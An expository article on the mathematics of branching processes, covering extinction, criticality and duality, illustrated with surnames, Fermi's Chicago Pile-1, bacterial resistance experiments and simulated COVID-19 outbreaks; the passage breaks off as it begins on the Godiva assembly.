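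Most of this variation arises early. The variance of Wₙ reaches 60 per cent of its final value by generation 5, 84 per cent by generation 10 and 97 per cent by generation 20. A line whose founder has four grandchildren has an expected W of 4/1.44 = 2.78, while a line whose founder has two has an expected W of 1.39. Chance will push both lines up or down later, but the larger is still expected to be twice the size of the smaller after another hundred generations. The smaller line does not tend to catch up, because the members of both lines have the same offspring distribution.

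The larger a line is, the less its future growth depends on chance. In the running example, the eventual W of a line with k members has a standard deviation of 2/√k times its expected value, which is 20 per cent for a line with 100 members and 2 per cent for one with 10,000.

A multiple in size can also be written as a lead in time. Since W mⁿ = mⁿ⁺ᵈ with

d = log W/log m

a line with a given W is d generations ahead of the mean curve mⁿ, or behind it if W is below one. A threefold lead is worth log 3/log 1.2, or about six generations. An average surviving line is therefore about as large as the mean curve will be six generations later. Surviving lines in generation 10 average 17.6 members, and the mean curve reaches 18.5 in generation 16.

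Morris, Maclean and Black (2023), in *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models*, apply this idea to an epidemic that starts with one infected person in a population of a million. Infection spreads at rate 0.95 and ends at rate 0.5 per unit of time, so early cases behave like a branching process that grows at rate 0.45. Later, as fewer people remain uninfected, the number of cases peaks and falls. The simulated epidemics that take off have similar growth rates and similarly shaped peaks, but chance differences early on make them peak at different times. A threefold difference in W shifts the whole curve by (log 3)/0.45, or about 2.4 units of time, which is a little longer than the average infection. The early differences therefore still matter after exponential growth ends, but they affect the timing of the peak much more than its height.

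W also determines how long a population takes to reach size K, which is roughly (log K − log W)/log m generations. *Computing the density of the Kesten-Stigum limit in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (2026) uses this to approximate when a population becomes large enough to be viable. In the running example, a line needs about 38 generations to reach a thousand members if W = 1, 32 if W = 3 and 28 if W = 6.

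The distribution of W rarely has a simple formula, but for Lotka's geometric distribution of sons, W among the surviving lines is exactly exponential. This can be checked by substituting it into the equation that links the founder's W to those of his sons. A surname at the upper quartile then has about 4.8 times as many bearers as one at the lower quartile, a difference equal to nearly seven generations of average growth, or roughly two centuries. Yet both surnames began with one man, and every man who carried either name had the same chances of leaving sons. Galton cautioned against inferring low fertility from a surname's disappearance, and the same caution applies to thriving surnames, because a fivefold difference between two old surnames is no evidence that one stock was more vigorous.

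### Expected to grow and likely to grow

If a line is more likely than not to have two or more members in some later generation, its expected size in that generation is above one, so m must be above one and the expected size grows with each generation. But the expected size can grow even when a line will probably die out. In the running example, it grows by a fifth in each generation, and two lines in three die out.

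A population whose expected size grows faster can be much more likely to die out. Suppose that an individual leaves 100 offspring with probability 0.02 and otherwise none. The mean number of offspring is m = 2, so the expected size doubles every generation, but 98% of founders have no offspring and the chance that a line lasts forever is about 1.6%. Now suppose that every individual leaves one offspring with probability 0.95 and two with probability 0.05. The mean is 1.05 and the expected size takes about 14 generations to double, but no line ever dies out, and the chance that a line has grown by the fourteenth generation is above one half.

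## Below one, at one, and what changes abruptly between them

If m is below one, a line's average size and chance of survival shrink together. The harder cases are at one and just on either side of it, where a line will almost certainly die out but may first grow very large.

### How quickly a subcritical line disappears

A line that is still alive in generation n has at least one member, so it adds at least one to the average size of that generation. The chance of being alive therefore cannot exceed the average:

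P(Zₙ > 0) ≤ mⁿ

In the subcritical version of the running example, an individual leaves two offspring with probability 0.4 and otherwise none. The mean is m = 0.8, so the upper limit on the chance of surviving to generation n shrinks by a fifth each generation. The exact chance, computed from the recursion qₙ = f(qₙ₋₁), is smaller because surviving lines have more than one member on average.

| Generation | Upper limit mⁿ | Chance that the line is alive | Mean size of lines still alive |
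|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.097 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.027 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 0.0115 | 0.0028 | 4.2 |

Unlike supercritical survivors, these lines level off at a mean size of about 4.2, so a line that has lasted a hundred generations is on average no larger than one that has lasted thirty. From about the tenth generation on, a surviving line has roughly one chance in five of dying out in the next generation, however old it is.

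### Everyone who ever lives

The total progeny of a founder is the number of individuals that ever live in its line, the founder included. In an outbreak of disease, it is the number of people who catch the infection from one first case, directly or through others, plus that case. Its average is the sum of the expected generation sizes:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m) if m < 1

When each individual has m offspring on average, with m below one, a process that starts with one individual has an average total population, across all generations, of 1/(1 − m). This is 5 at m = 0.8, 100 at m = 0.99 and 1,000 at m = 0.999. Raising m from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore increases the average total tenfold, although m itself changes by less than one per cent.

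Counting the founder separately from its descendants gives the same answer. If E is the expected total, the founder contributes one and each of its m expected children starts a line with expected total E, so E = 1 + mE. At m = 1.2 the only finite solution is −5, which is impossible for a number of individuals. Infinity also satisfies the equation, and it is the correct answer whenever m is one or more. Watson made a similar mistake when he chose the wrong one of two solutions.

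The same split gives the variance V of the total. The children's lines vary independently, which contributes mV on average. The number of children also varies, and each extra child adds 1/(1 − m) individuals on average, which contributes σ²/(1 − m)². Hence V = mV + σ²/(1 − m)², or

V = σ²/(1 − m)³

For individuals that leave either two offspring or none, this gives:

| m | Average total | Standard deviation of the total | Chance that the founder has no offspring |
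|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 11 | 0.600 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.505 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 0.5005 |

At m = 0.999, about half of all lines consist of the founder alone, yet the mean line size is a thousand members. A few very large lines account for nearly all of that mean. An estimate from a few dozen lines would probably be far too low, and occasionally far too high.

The complete distribution comes from the left-handedness argument. Suppose that each individual is left-handed with probability u, and let h(u) be the chance that a line dies out with only left-handers in it. The founder must be left-handed, and so must everyone in the lines of its children, so

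h(u) = u f(h(u))

as an exercise in the notes from Durham University asks students to show. At u = 1 this becomes the equation for the extinction probability, because a line has a finite total exactly when it dies out. At m = 0.8 the solution begins 0.6u + 0.144u³ + 0.069u⁵. So 60% of lines have one member, 14% have three and 7% have five. The remaining 19% average about 19 members each, which brings the overall average up to 5.

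### A steady source of founders

Suppose now that one new founder arrives from outside in every generation. Each line still dies out, but the population as a whole persists, because new lines keep replacing the old ones. If the expected population is now A, the next generation has mA offspring and one newcomer on average. The level that reproduces itself satisfies A = mA + 1, so

A = 1/(1 − m)

This equals the expected total progeny of one founder, because today's population contains the newest founder, the children of the previous one, the grandchildren of the one before that, and so on. Those groups have expected sizes 1, m, m² and so on, which sum to the expected total progeny of a single line.

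If each case of a disease infects 0.8 other people on average and travellers bring one case into a country per generation, the country has five cases in a typical generation, one from abroad and four from local infection. The count stays roughly level, so someone looking only at the total might conclude that each case infects one other person on average. To estimate m correctly, health officials have to know how many cases came from abroad.

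A population that starts at zero closes a fraction 1 − m of the remaining gap to its final level in each generation. It gets halfway there in about 3 generations at m = 0.8, 69 at m = 0.99 and 693 at m = 0.999. The final level also rises as m approaches one.

Chance still matters when there are few founders. With one founder per generation and m = 0.999, the population averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 700. With 10,000 founders per generation, the average is ten million and the standard deviation is about 71,000, less than one per cent of the average.

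If one new founder arrives each generation and the mean number of offspring, m, is exactly one, the expected population has no steady level. It grows linearly without limit, by one individual per generation. If m is above one, it grows exponentially.

### Exactly one

Every critical line dies out, but the expected size of each generation stays at one, so the expected total progeny, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, is infinite.

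To see how this works, let xₙ be the chance that a line is alive in generation n. The founder's line is alive in generation n + 1 if at least one child has descendants n generations after it. Call such a child successful. Since m = 1, the expected number of successful children is xₙ. A founder with two successful children counts twice in this figure, so we subtract one for each successful pair. When m = 1, an individual's children form σ²/2 pairs on average, and both members of a pair are successful with probability xₙ². Larger groups of successful children are too rare to matter once xₙ is small. Therefore

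xₙ₊₁ ≈ xₙ − (σ²/2) xₙ²

The reciprocal of xₙ then grows by about σ²/2 in each generation, which makes it about nσ²/2 after many generations:

P(Zₙ > 0) ≈ 2/(nσ²)

The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found this estimate in 1938. It requires a finite offspring variance and becomes accurate slowly as the generations pass. For Bienaymé's families, which have two sons or none at even odds, it gives 0.2 in generation 10 and 0.02 in generation 100, while the exact values are 0.139 and 0.0188. For the 35 generations in Bienaymé's example, it gives 0.057, and the exact value is 0.049.

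The average over all lines stays at one, so the living lines must average 1/xₙ members. This is about nσ²/2, which grows only in proportion to time. The Durham notes work through a case with exact formulas. An individual has no offspring with probability 1/2, one with probability 1/4, two with probability 1/8 and so on, so m = 1 and σ² = 2. One line in n + 1 is alive in generation n, and the living lines average n + 1 members.

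The same arithmetic shows how quickly surnames disappear in Watson and Galton's population of constant size. In their simplest example, σ² is 2/3. If a million men started with different surnames, about 3,000 surnames would be left after a thousand generations, each with about 330 men on average, and the population would still be about a million.

In 1947 Kolmogorov's student Akiva Yaglom described how the sizes of the surviving lines vary. If the variance is finite, then for any z above zero

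P(Zₙ/n > z, given that Zₙ > 0) → exp(−2z/σ²)

as n grows. The limit is an exponential distribution with mean σ²/2, whatever the details of the offspring distribution. Among Bienaymé's families, those that survive for a thousand generations average about 500 members. Half of them have fewer than about 350, and one in twenty has more than about 1,500.

At m = 1, half of Bienaymé's families end with the first man, yet the average lifetime of a family is infinite, because the chance of surviving to generation n shrinks like 1/n and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. The total progeny, the number of members over a family's lifetime, has an even heavier tail. A family that lasts n generations has roughly n members in many of them, and so about n² in all. To reach a total of N, it must last about √N generations, and the chance of that is of the order of 1/√N. About one of Bienaymé's families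 in 125 has more than 10,000 members in all, and about one in 1,250 has more than a million. Totals a hundred times larger are only ten times rarer, so the average total is also infinite.

### What is smooth and what is not

Mathematicians call the change at m = 1 a phase transition, the physicists' term for changes such as water freezing. The comparison suggests that a population behaves very differently as soon as m passes one, but in any given generation it does not. Compare two processes on either side of the threshold by six parts in ten thousand:

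| Generation | Expected size, m = 0.9994 | Expected size, m = 1 | Expected size, m = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.994 | 1 | 1.006 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 1 | about 400 |

The three cases are nearly identical for the first hundred generations. They become clearly different only after a number of generations comparable to 1/|m − 1|, which here is about 1,700. For surnames, at three generations per century, that is more than fifty thousand years.

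For every fixed n, the expected size mⁿ of generation n is a smooth function of m, including at m = 1. The expected number of individuals born up to a fixed generation is a finite sum of such powers, so it is smooth too. Up to generation 1,000, it is about 750, 1,000 and 1,370 for the three processes. The abrupt change appears when the number of generations goes to infinity. The expected total is then 1,667 at m = 0.9994 and infinite at m = 1 and above.

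The expected total rises continuously and without bound as m approaches one from below, reaching a million at m = 0.999999.

The probability of surviving for ever is zero for every m up to and including one, then rises from zero without a jump. For individuals with two offspring or none, it is 0.0012 at m = 1.0006, 0.020 at m = 1.01 and 0.33 at m = 1.2. Just above the threshold it is roughly 2(m − 1), so the graph has a kink at m = 1. The kink appears only in the limit of infinitely many generations. The probability of surviving to generation 1,000 rises smoothly through m = 1, with about 14 lines in 10,000 still alive at m = 0.9994, 20 at m = 1 and 26 at m = 1.0006.

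It is also hard to tell by counting offspring whether the mean is above or below one. An average over N individuals has a standard error of σ/√N, so if σ is about one, it takes some 11 million individuals to bring two standard errors down to 0.0006. A quicker way is to feed the process from a steady source and watch whether the population levels off. Physicists in Chicago did this with neutrons in December 1942.

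### Chicago Pile-1

When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it may split (fission) and release two or three new neutrons. Each of these may split another nucleus, escape, or be absorbed by a nucleus that does not split. A neutron's offspring are the neutrons released by any fission it causes. The average number of offspring per neutron is the neutron multiplication factor k, which corresponds to m.

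Chicago Pile-1 was a stack of graphite bricks containing lumps of uranium and uranium oxide, built in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's stadium. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to cause fission. As the pile grew, a smaller share of the neutrons escaped through its surface, so k rose with every layer.

The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi directed the work. As Fermi (1952) explained in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, the declassified text of his wartime report, the pile needed no outside source of neutrons during construction because uranium steadily emits a few by itself. Below k = 1, the number of neutrons should therefore settle at a multiple of this source, and the multiple should grow as k approaches one. The physicists left an indium foil near the centre of the pile every night and measured its radioactivity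 in the morning. They recorded 42 counts a minute at 15 layers, 470 at 36, 1,940 at 47 and 12,400 at 54.

It is hard to judge by eye when a rising series like this will reach infinity, but much easier to judge when its reciprocal will reach zero. Fermi also had to allow for the size of the pile. If a lattice would have k exactly one at infinite size, the reading at the centre grows as the square of the radius, so he divided the squared radius by the reading. The result fell from 390 at 15 layers to 149 at 36 and 9.5 at 54. Extrapolated from these measurements below the threshold, the curve reached zero at about the 56th layer. The crew added a 57th layer and stopped. Strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, kept k below one, and any single strip was enough.

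The US Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) tells what happened on 2 December. With the other absorbers out, the physicist George Weil drew the last cadmium rod from the pile in stages, while a pen traced the neutron level on paper. At 10:37 a.m. Fermi had him pull it out until 13 feet remained inside. Fermi pointed to where he expected the pen to level off on the graph, and a few minutes later it leveled off there. Weil pulled the rod out further several times, and each time the level rose and then steadied. At about 11:35 an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile because somebody had set its trigger level too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

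In the afternoon the level rose and steadied again. Then Fermi asked for another foot and told a colleague that the trace would now "climb and continue to climb". He could not confirm this in the first minute, because the level rises at first whether k is just below or just above one. He calculated the rate of increase from the counters, then did so twice more over the next few minutes. The rate stayed proportional to the level, which meant the growth was exponential, and he announced that the reaction was self-sustaining.

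With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006. Accounts differ slightly on how fast the level rose. Fermi wrote that it grew by "a factor of 2 every minute", but also that the "relaxation time" was about two minutes. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account that the US government released in 1945, explains relaxation time as the time the level takes to double. By that definition the pile doubled every two minutes, which is the usual figure in popular accounts. Physicists more often use the term for the time the level takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. A two-minute relaxation time would then mean doubling about every 83 seconds, which is closer to Fermi's other figure.

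The length of the run is also uncertain. The Department of Energy's history gives it as 28 minutes, from 3:25 to 3:53, but a footnote moves the start to 3:36, which would make it 17 minutes. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which uses the pile in an argument about AI, calculates a 16,000-fold rise from 28 minutes of doubling every two minutes. That is hard to reconcile with Fermi's measurements. According to the Smyth Report, the pile reached about half a watt. By Fermi's formula for converting foil readings into power, one sixteen-thousandth of that is roughly what the pile produced at 25 layers, and at 54 layers it was already producing nearly 0.003 watts. A rise of a few hundredfold at most seems more likely, and the pile could have achieved that in 17 minutes by doubling every two minutes.

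### Why the pile rose slowly

At k = 1.0006 the level doubles in about 1,150 generations. In a graphite pile, about a thousandth of a second typically passes between a neutron's release and the next fission, so one would expect the level to double in about a second. Weil, working a rod by hand, could hardly have controlled growth that fast.

He had more time because a small fraction of the neutrons appeared late. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a declassified American report, divides fission neutrons into prompt ones, which appear almost instantly, and delayed ones, which appear seconds later. In uranium-235, the isotope that sustained the reaction, about 0.65% are delayed, by about 13 seconds on average.

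The delayed neutrons are few, but they change the process considerably. Without them, the multiplication factor of the Chicago pile would have been 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994, so the prompt neutrons alone formed a subcritical process in which each founder had an expected total progeny of about 170. Those 170 neutrons led to about 1.1 delayed neutrons, each of which founded a new prompt family about 13 seconds later. The number of founders therefore grew by about a tenth every 13 seconds and doubled in about a minute and a half, in fair agreement with Fermi's figures.

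Delayed neutrons also slowed the pile's approach to a steady level below k = 1. Fermi reported that with the rod one centimetre from the critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. This made the pile easy to manage. An operator could let the level rise, push the rod back to about the critical position, and then hold the level steady by occasionally moving the rod a centimetre or two. Ten days after the first run, the team raised the power to about 200 watts and went no higher because of the radiation outside the building.

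The response is slow only while the prompt neutrons alone are subcritical. If k rises above about 1.0065, they can sustain the reaction without the delayed neutrons, and the level can double in a small fraction of a second. Even with every absorber out, the Chicago pile was less than a tenth of the way from k = 1 to that threshold.

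## Why a supercritical process can still die out early

With its cadmium rods withdrawn, the Chicago pile had a multiplication factor just above one, and its neutron level rose smoothly. If the same pile had started with a single neutron, that neutron's descendants would almost certainly have died out. The real pile grew reliably because it held a great many neutrons. A process with m above one is at serious risk of extinction only while its population is small.

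### Size protects a line, age does not

In the supercritical running example, an individual leaves two offspring with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4, so m = 1.2 and q = 2/3. A generation is the last if all its members are childless. The probability of this is 0.4 for a generation of one, 0.16 for two, about 0.01 for five and about 0.0001 for ten. The offspring distribution is the same in every case, but in a larger generation more individuals must independently have no offspring.

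A line can also shrink over several generations before it vanishes, so its total risk of extinction is larger than these figures. To find it, we can treat individuals as reproducing one at a time instead of a generation at a time, which doesn't change whether the line dies out. Each individual is replaced either by two offspring, which raises the population by one, or by none, which lowers it by one. The population therefore changes like the fortune of a gambler who wins one coin with probability 0.6 and loses one with probability 0.4.

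A line with ten members can die out only by falling to nine, then eight, and so on down to zero. The chance of ever falling by one is 2/3 at every level, because the odds never change. A line with ten members therefore dies out with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017. Ten founders face the same risk, because all ten of their independent lines must die out.

The table compares this process with one much closer to the threshold, in which an individual has two offspring with probability 0.51 and otherwise none. This second process has m = 1.02 and q = 0.49/0.51, or about 0.961.

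| Founders | Chance that some line lasts, m = 1.2 | Chance that some line lasts, m = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.868 | 0.181 |
| 10 | 0.983 | 0.330 |
| 20 | 0.9997 | 0.551 |
| 75 | practically 1 | 0.950 |

Most lines that die out do so early. In the earlier extinction table for m = 1.2, 66.7% of lines eventually die out and 60.2% are dead by generation 5, so nine in ten extinctions happen within five generations. Six in ten happen in the first generation, when the founder has no offspring.

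About 5% of the lines still alive in generation 10 will die out later, mostly lines that have stayed small. Lines alive in generation 10 average 17.6 members, and a line with 18 members has only about one chance in 1,500 of dying out. A line with two members dies out with probability 0.44, the same as a process that starts with two founders, because the risk depends on a line's current size and not on how long it has lasted.

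### Survival just above the threshold

The counting argument behind Kolmogorov's estimate at m = 1 also gives the chance of survival just above it. Let x be the probability that a founder's line lasts for ever, so x = 1 − q, and now call a child successful if its own line lasts for ever. The founder has mx successful children on average, and the correction for successful pairs is again about (σ²/2)x², so

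x ≈ mx − (σ²/2)x²

Dividing by x and rearranging gives

1 − q ≈ 2(m − 1)/σ²

For individuals that leave two offspring or none, σ² is close to one near the threshold, so the formula gives approximately the 2(m − 1) mentioned earlier. At m = 1.02 the formula gives a survival probability of 4.0%, and the exact value is 3.9%. At m = 1.2 it gives 42%, but the exact value is 33%, so the formula is inaccurate that far from the threshold.

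The formula also gives the number of founders needed to make survival likely. If each founder's line survives with a small probability x, the probability that all N lines die out is close to e^(−Nx), which falls to 5% when Nx is about 3. The number needed is therefore about 3/x, or 1.5σ²/(m − 1). A 95% chance of survival takes 8 founders at m = 1.2, 75 at m = 1.02, and about 1,500 at m = 1.001.

A population of 75 founders with m = 1.02 gains an average of only 1.5 members in the first generation, while chance typically moves the total up or down by eight or nine. Such a population will often shrink at first, but it is safe because it can survive a run of losses that would wipe out a smaller one.

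Haldane's 1927 result about new mutations is a special case. In a population of constant size, an ordinary copy of a gene leaves one copy in the next generation on average. If a new mutation gives its carriers a small advantage s, each copy leaves 1 + s copies on average. If the number of copies also follows a Poisson distribution, its variance equals its mean, so σ² is about one and the chance that the mutation becomes established is about 2s.

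A mutation with a 1% advantage is therefore lost about 98 times in 100. On average it has to arise about 50 times before one copy founds a lasting line. If some individuals leave far more offspring than others, σ² is larger and the mutation has to arise more often. The result describes the period when carriers of the mutation are rare. Once they make up a sizeable share of the population, they compete with one another, so their lines are no longer independent.

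### Single bacteria under an antibiotic

Bacteria allow a direct test, because an experimenter can start hundreds of cultures from one or two cells each. Alexander and MacLean (2020), in *Stochastic bacterial population dynamics restrict the establishment of antibiotic resistance*, did this with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that causes serious infections and often evolves drug resistance. Their main strain carried a gene that protects it against the antibiotic streptomycin. In the standard test, which starts with about 100,000 cells, the strain's minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), the lowest concentration that prevents visible growth, was 2,048 micrograms of streptomycin per millilitre.

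Alexander and MacLean diluted the bacteria so that each culture received between one and three cells on average, added streptomycin at various fractions of the MIC, and counted how many of 96 cultures in each condition turned cloudy within three days. Some cultures received no cells by chance. If a culture receives N cells on average and each establishes a lasting line with probability x, independently of the others, the culture stays clear with probability e^(−Nx). They used this relation to estimate x from the share of clear cultures, and expressed the result relative to cultures without the drug.

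At 1/32 of the MIC, the drug had no detectable effect on a cell's chance of founding a population. At 1/16, the chance fell to between 55% and 73% of its drug-free value in two experiments, and at 1/8 it fell to between 3% and 5%. So cells that were resistant by the standard measure nearly always failed to found a population at an eighth of their MIC. For a second strain, resistant to the antibiotic meropenem, the corresponding figure was about 5% at 1/8 of its own MIC, and none of its cells founded a population at 1/4.

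A large culture can grow even when each cell is unlikely to found a lasting line. If each cell has a 4% chance, about 4,000 of 100,000 cells will found one, and the culture is almost certain to grow. The standard test shows no growth only when the chance per cell has dropped to roughly one in 100,000. When Alexander and MacLean repeated the test with between 100 and 100,000 cells, the measured MIC rose with the number of cells. They also varied the volume of liquid separately from the number of cells, because crowded cells might help or hinder one another. Within the range they tried, the result depended on the total number of cells, not their density.

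A single value of x accounted for cultures whose starting numbers of cells varied about a thousandfold, with no significant departure from the formula at any concentration tested. This supports the theory's assumption that the result for one founder can be extended to many.

Another of their experiments fits less well. They started 60 cultures with about 100 cells each at 1/8 of the MIC, and only 15 grew. If each cell had even a 3% chance of leaving surviving descendants, about 57 cultures should have grown. Growth in only 15 implies a chance nearer 0.3%, so the value of x that fit one set of cultures did not hold for another.

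The odds that a bacterium would divide rather than die probably changed during the experiment, so the 4% chance of establishment does not translate reliably into a mean offspring number. In the cultures started with 100 cells, the number of living cells first declined, and there was no sign of growth for at least seven or eight hours. If each bacterium had either divided in two or died, with fixed odds, a 4% chance would correspond to about 51 divisions for every 49 deaths, or m = 1.02. The experiment also cannot show that identical cells had different fates by chance. Some cells may have been better prepared from the start, for instance because they were making more of the protective enzyme, and x would then be an average over cells with different prospects.

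A dose well below the MIC may stop a single new resistant mutant with high probability, but it will do little if thousands of resistant cells are present when treatment begins. Surrounding cells can also affect a single mutant's chances. At 1/8 of the MIC, a resistant cell's chance of establishing rose from near zero to 65% when it was surrounded by a dense population of non-resistant cells, perhaps because they absorbed streptomycin. *Stochastic establishment of β-lactam-resistant Escherichia coli mutants reveals conditions for collective resistance* examines a related case, in which resistant bacteria protect one another by breaking down the antibiotic around them.

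### Same mean, different risk

The survival formula has σ² in the denominator, so two populations with the same mean can face quite different risks. All the distributions in this table have m = 1.2:

| Offspring | σ² | Chance of none | Extinction probability q | Founders for 95% safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (0.8) or two (0.2) | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| None (0.2), one (0.6) or three (0.2) | 0.96 | 0.2 | 0.618 | 7 |
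| None (0.4) or two (0.6) | 0.96 | 0.4 | 0.667 | 8 |
| Poisson | 1.2 | 0.301 | 0.686 | 8 |
| Geometric | 2.64 | 0.455 | 0.833 | 17 |

In the geometric distribution, the probabilities of having 0, 1, 2, … offspring fall by a constant factor at each step. Its extinction probability is 1/m. More of its mean comes from a few large families, which the table's other distributions rarely or never produce. Those families raise the mean, but many founders still have no offspring, so it takes about twice as many founders to make extinction unlikely.

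Calculating q exactly requires the whole offspring distribution, although the mean and variance are enough to approximate it when m is close to 1. The second and third rows have the same mean and variance, yet their values of q differ by five percentage points. The chance of having no offspring does not determine q either. A Poisson founder is less likely to be childless than a two-or-none founder, but its line is slightly more likely to die out, because Poisson individuals quite often have exactly one child, which leaves the line as vulnerable to extinction as it was before.

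The average number of offspring, m, is fairly easy to estimate when most individuals have similar numbers. When the average depends on rare large families, a sample may miss them or happen to include several. The estimates of m and the variance σ² will then be poor, which makes the risk of extinction hard to estimate.

### Failed lines look subcritical

The history of an extinct line is little help in telling whether it was subcritical and bound to die out, or supercritical and unlucky.

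The small family tree drawn in the first section has probability 0.0055 in the supercritical version. In the subcritical version, where the chances of two offspring and no offspring are swapped, it has probability 0.4³ × 0.6⁴, or 0.0083. The supercritical probability is two-thirds of the subcritical one.

The ratio of a tree's probability in the supercritical process to its probability in the subcritical one is the same for every finite tree. Each parent adds one to the living population and each childless individual subtracts one, so a family that starts with one member and ends with none has exactly one more childless member than it has parents. If we pair each parent with a childless member, each pair contributes 0.6 × 0.4, which stays the same when the two probabilities are swapped. The childless member left over makes the ratio 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, which is also q. So if we keep only the supercritical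 lines that die out and rescale their probabilities to add up to one, we get exactly the subcritical process.

This correspondence is called duality, and it holds for any offspring distribution with m above one and some chance of childlessness. The founder has k children and all their lines die out with probability pₖqᵏ. Dividing by q, the probability that the founder's line dies out at all, gives the offspring distribution within failed lines:

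pₖqᵏ⁻¹ for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Among lines that die out, large families are rarer, because a line with many children is unlikely to die out. The mean number of children in these lines is f′(q), the slope of the generating function where its curve first meets the diagonal, which is always below one. If offspring numbers are Poisson with mean 1.2, those in the lines that die out are also Poisson, with mean 0.82. Hansen (1960), in *Assembly of Fissionable Material in the Presence of a Weak Neutron Source*, likewise found that the neutron chains that die out in a supercritical assembly have the same lengths as those in a matching subcritical one.

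All the earlier results for subcritical lines also apply to supercritical lines that die out. At m = 1.2, the lines that die out have five members on average, like lines at m = 0.8. At m = 1.02 they behave like lines at m = 0.98 and average 50 members, while at m = 1.8 they behave like lines at m = 0.2 and average 1.25. When a strongly supercritical process dies out, it nearly always does so at the first step. Near the threshold, some lines get quite large before they die out, so the extinction of a line with several hundred members does not prove that m was below one.

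When a line dies out, that is some evidence against supercriticality, and duality lets us calculate how much. Suppose we think m = 1.2 and m = 0.8 equally likely, and then one line dies out. Its tree was two-thirds as probable at 1.2 as at 0.8, whatever its size or duration, so the odds on m = 1.2 move from even to 2:3. Ten extinctions out of ten would move them to about 1:58. Distinguishing m = 1.02 from m = 0.98 takes many more lines, because each extinction shifts the odds by only 4%, and it takes 75 in a row to reach 1:20.

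### Simulated outbreaks of SARS-CoV-2

Early outbreaks of disease can die out in this way, but most leave no record, so Pekar, Worobey and colleagues (2021) simulated them in *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province*. Each simulation began with one infected person in a network where people had 16 contacts on average and a few had a great many. The infection and recovery rates came from a model fitted to Wuhan in January 2020, before the lockdown. The simulated epidemics that took off doubled about every four days.

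In this model of a virus that went on to cause a pandemic, only 29.7% of introductions led to a self-sustaining epidemic. The rest died out, half of them by the eighth day. In the typical failure, the first case infected no one else. Of all the failures, 95% had between one and nine infections, and the largest had 44.

Outbreaks failed less often when the virus spread faster: the failure rate was 80.5% when the epidemic's average doubling time was 5.3 days and 53.6% when it was 3.1 days. Pekar and colleagues also simulated a virus emerging in a rural area by removing half or three-quarters of the contacts without changing the chance of infection per contact. The failure rates rose to 94.5% and 99.6%, respectively. Removing contacts reduces m, so many of the outbreaks with three-quarters of contacts removed may have had little prospect of growth.

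In the model, replacing the network with one that had the same average number of contacts but no highly connected people raised the failure rate from 70.3% to 83.7%. Lower variance alone should have reduced the failure rate, but the comparison fixed the average number of contacts rather than m, the average number of people a case infects. Highly connected people are more likely to catch the virus and then have more people to pass it to, so the uneven network probably had a higher m as well as a higher σ². The result is informative about cities, but it does not test the effect of variance at a fixed mean.

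*Reconstruction of the transmission dynamics of the first COVID-19 epidemic wave* reports similar results for Thailand. In its simulations, 64.1% of introductions died out, after 9.6 days on average. In about 78% of those that died out, the first case infected nobody.

All these percentages follow from the models' assumptions, and no one has counted real introductions to compare with them. Pekar and colleagues point to reported cases in France and California, in December 2019 and January 2020, that led to no sustained transmission. These cases fit the model's predictions, but they cannot confirm a figure of 70%.

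The simulations also show why the outbreak that became the pandemic was hard to notice. Pekar and colleagues estimated that the first person in Hubei caught the virus around 4 November 2019, and that about four people were infected on 17 November and nine on 1 December. After about a month, the outbreak was still no larger than some of those that died out.

If each introduction has a 30% chance of taking hold, the chance that at least one does is 51% for two independent introductions, 83% for five and 96% for nine. Avoiding an outbreak after one or two imported cases is therefore little evidence that the next ones will die out too. Pekar and colleagues similarly conclude that viruses like SARS-CoV-2 may often jump from animals to humans even though pandemics are rare.

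### Repeated tries

Founders can also arrive over time, say one in each generation. If m is below one, these arrivals keep the population at a stable level. Once m is above one, a founder eventually starts a lasting line, even at m = 1.02, where each has only a 3.9% chance of doing so.

On average the first lasting line starts after about 25 generations, since 1/0.039 is 25.5. Half the time it has started by the eighteenth founder, and one time in twenty more than 75 founders fail first. This matches the earlier figure of 75 because the chance that at least one independent founder succeeds is the same whether they arrive together or one by one. Past failures don't shorten the remaining wait, which still averages about 25 generations after 50 failed founders.

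Until a lasting line begins, every line present will eventually die out, so by duality the population behaves as if m were 0.98. With one founder per generation, its average size climbs towards 50. Someone who watched it level off could wrongly conclude that m was below one. Fermi could trust the levelling off of his pile because his source supplied so many neutrons that a long run of lines all dying out was unlikely.

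How strong does a source have to be before this randomness disappears? Suppose that c founders arrive per generation. They start lasting lines at a rate of about 2c(m − 1)/σ² per generation. An established line takes about 1/(m − 1) generations to grow by a factor of e. During that time the source starts

2c/σ²

more lasting lines on average. The distance from the threshold has cancelled out. If this number is large, many lines contribute to the growing population and their luck averages out, which gives a predictable start. If it is far below one, the first lasting line has grown enormous before the second appears, and the timing of the whole population depends on one event. Hansen used this comparison to define a weak neutron source.

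### Waiting for a burst in Godiva

Physicists tested the idea at Los Alamos with Godiva, a bare assembly of highly enriched uranium. The operators quickly brought the pieces together until prompt neutrons alone could sustain a chain reaction. The only neutron source was the uranium's own spontaneous fission. The reaction grew rapidly until the metal heated up and expanded, which pushed the multiplication factor back below one.

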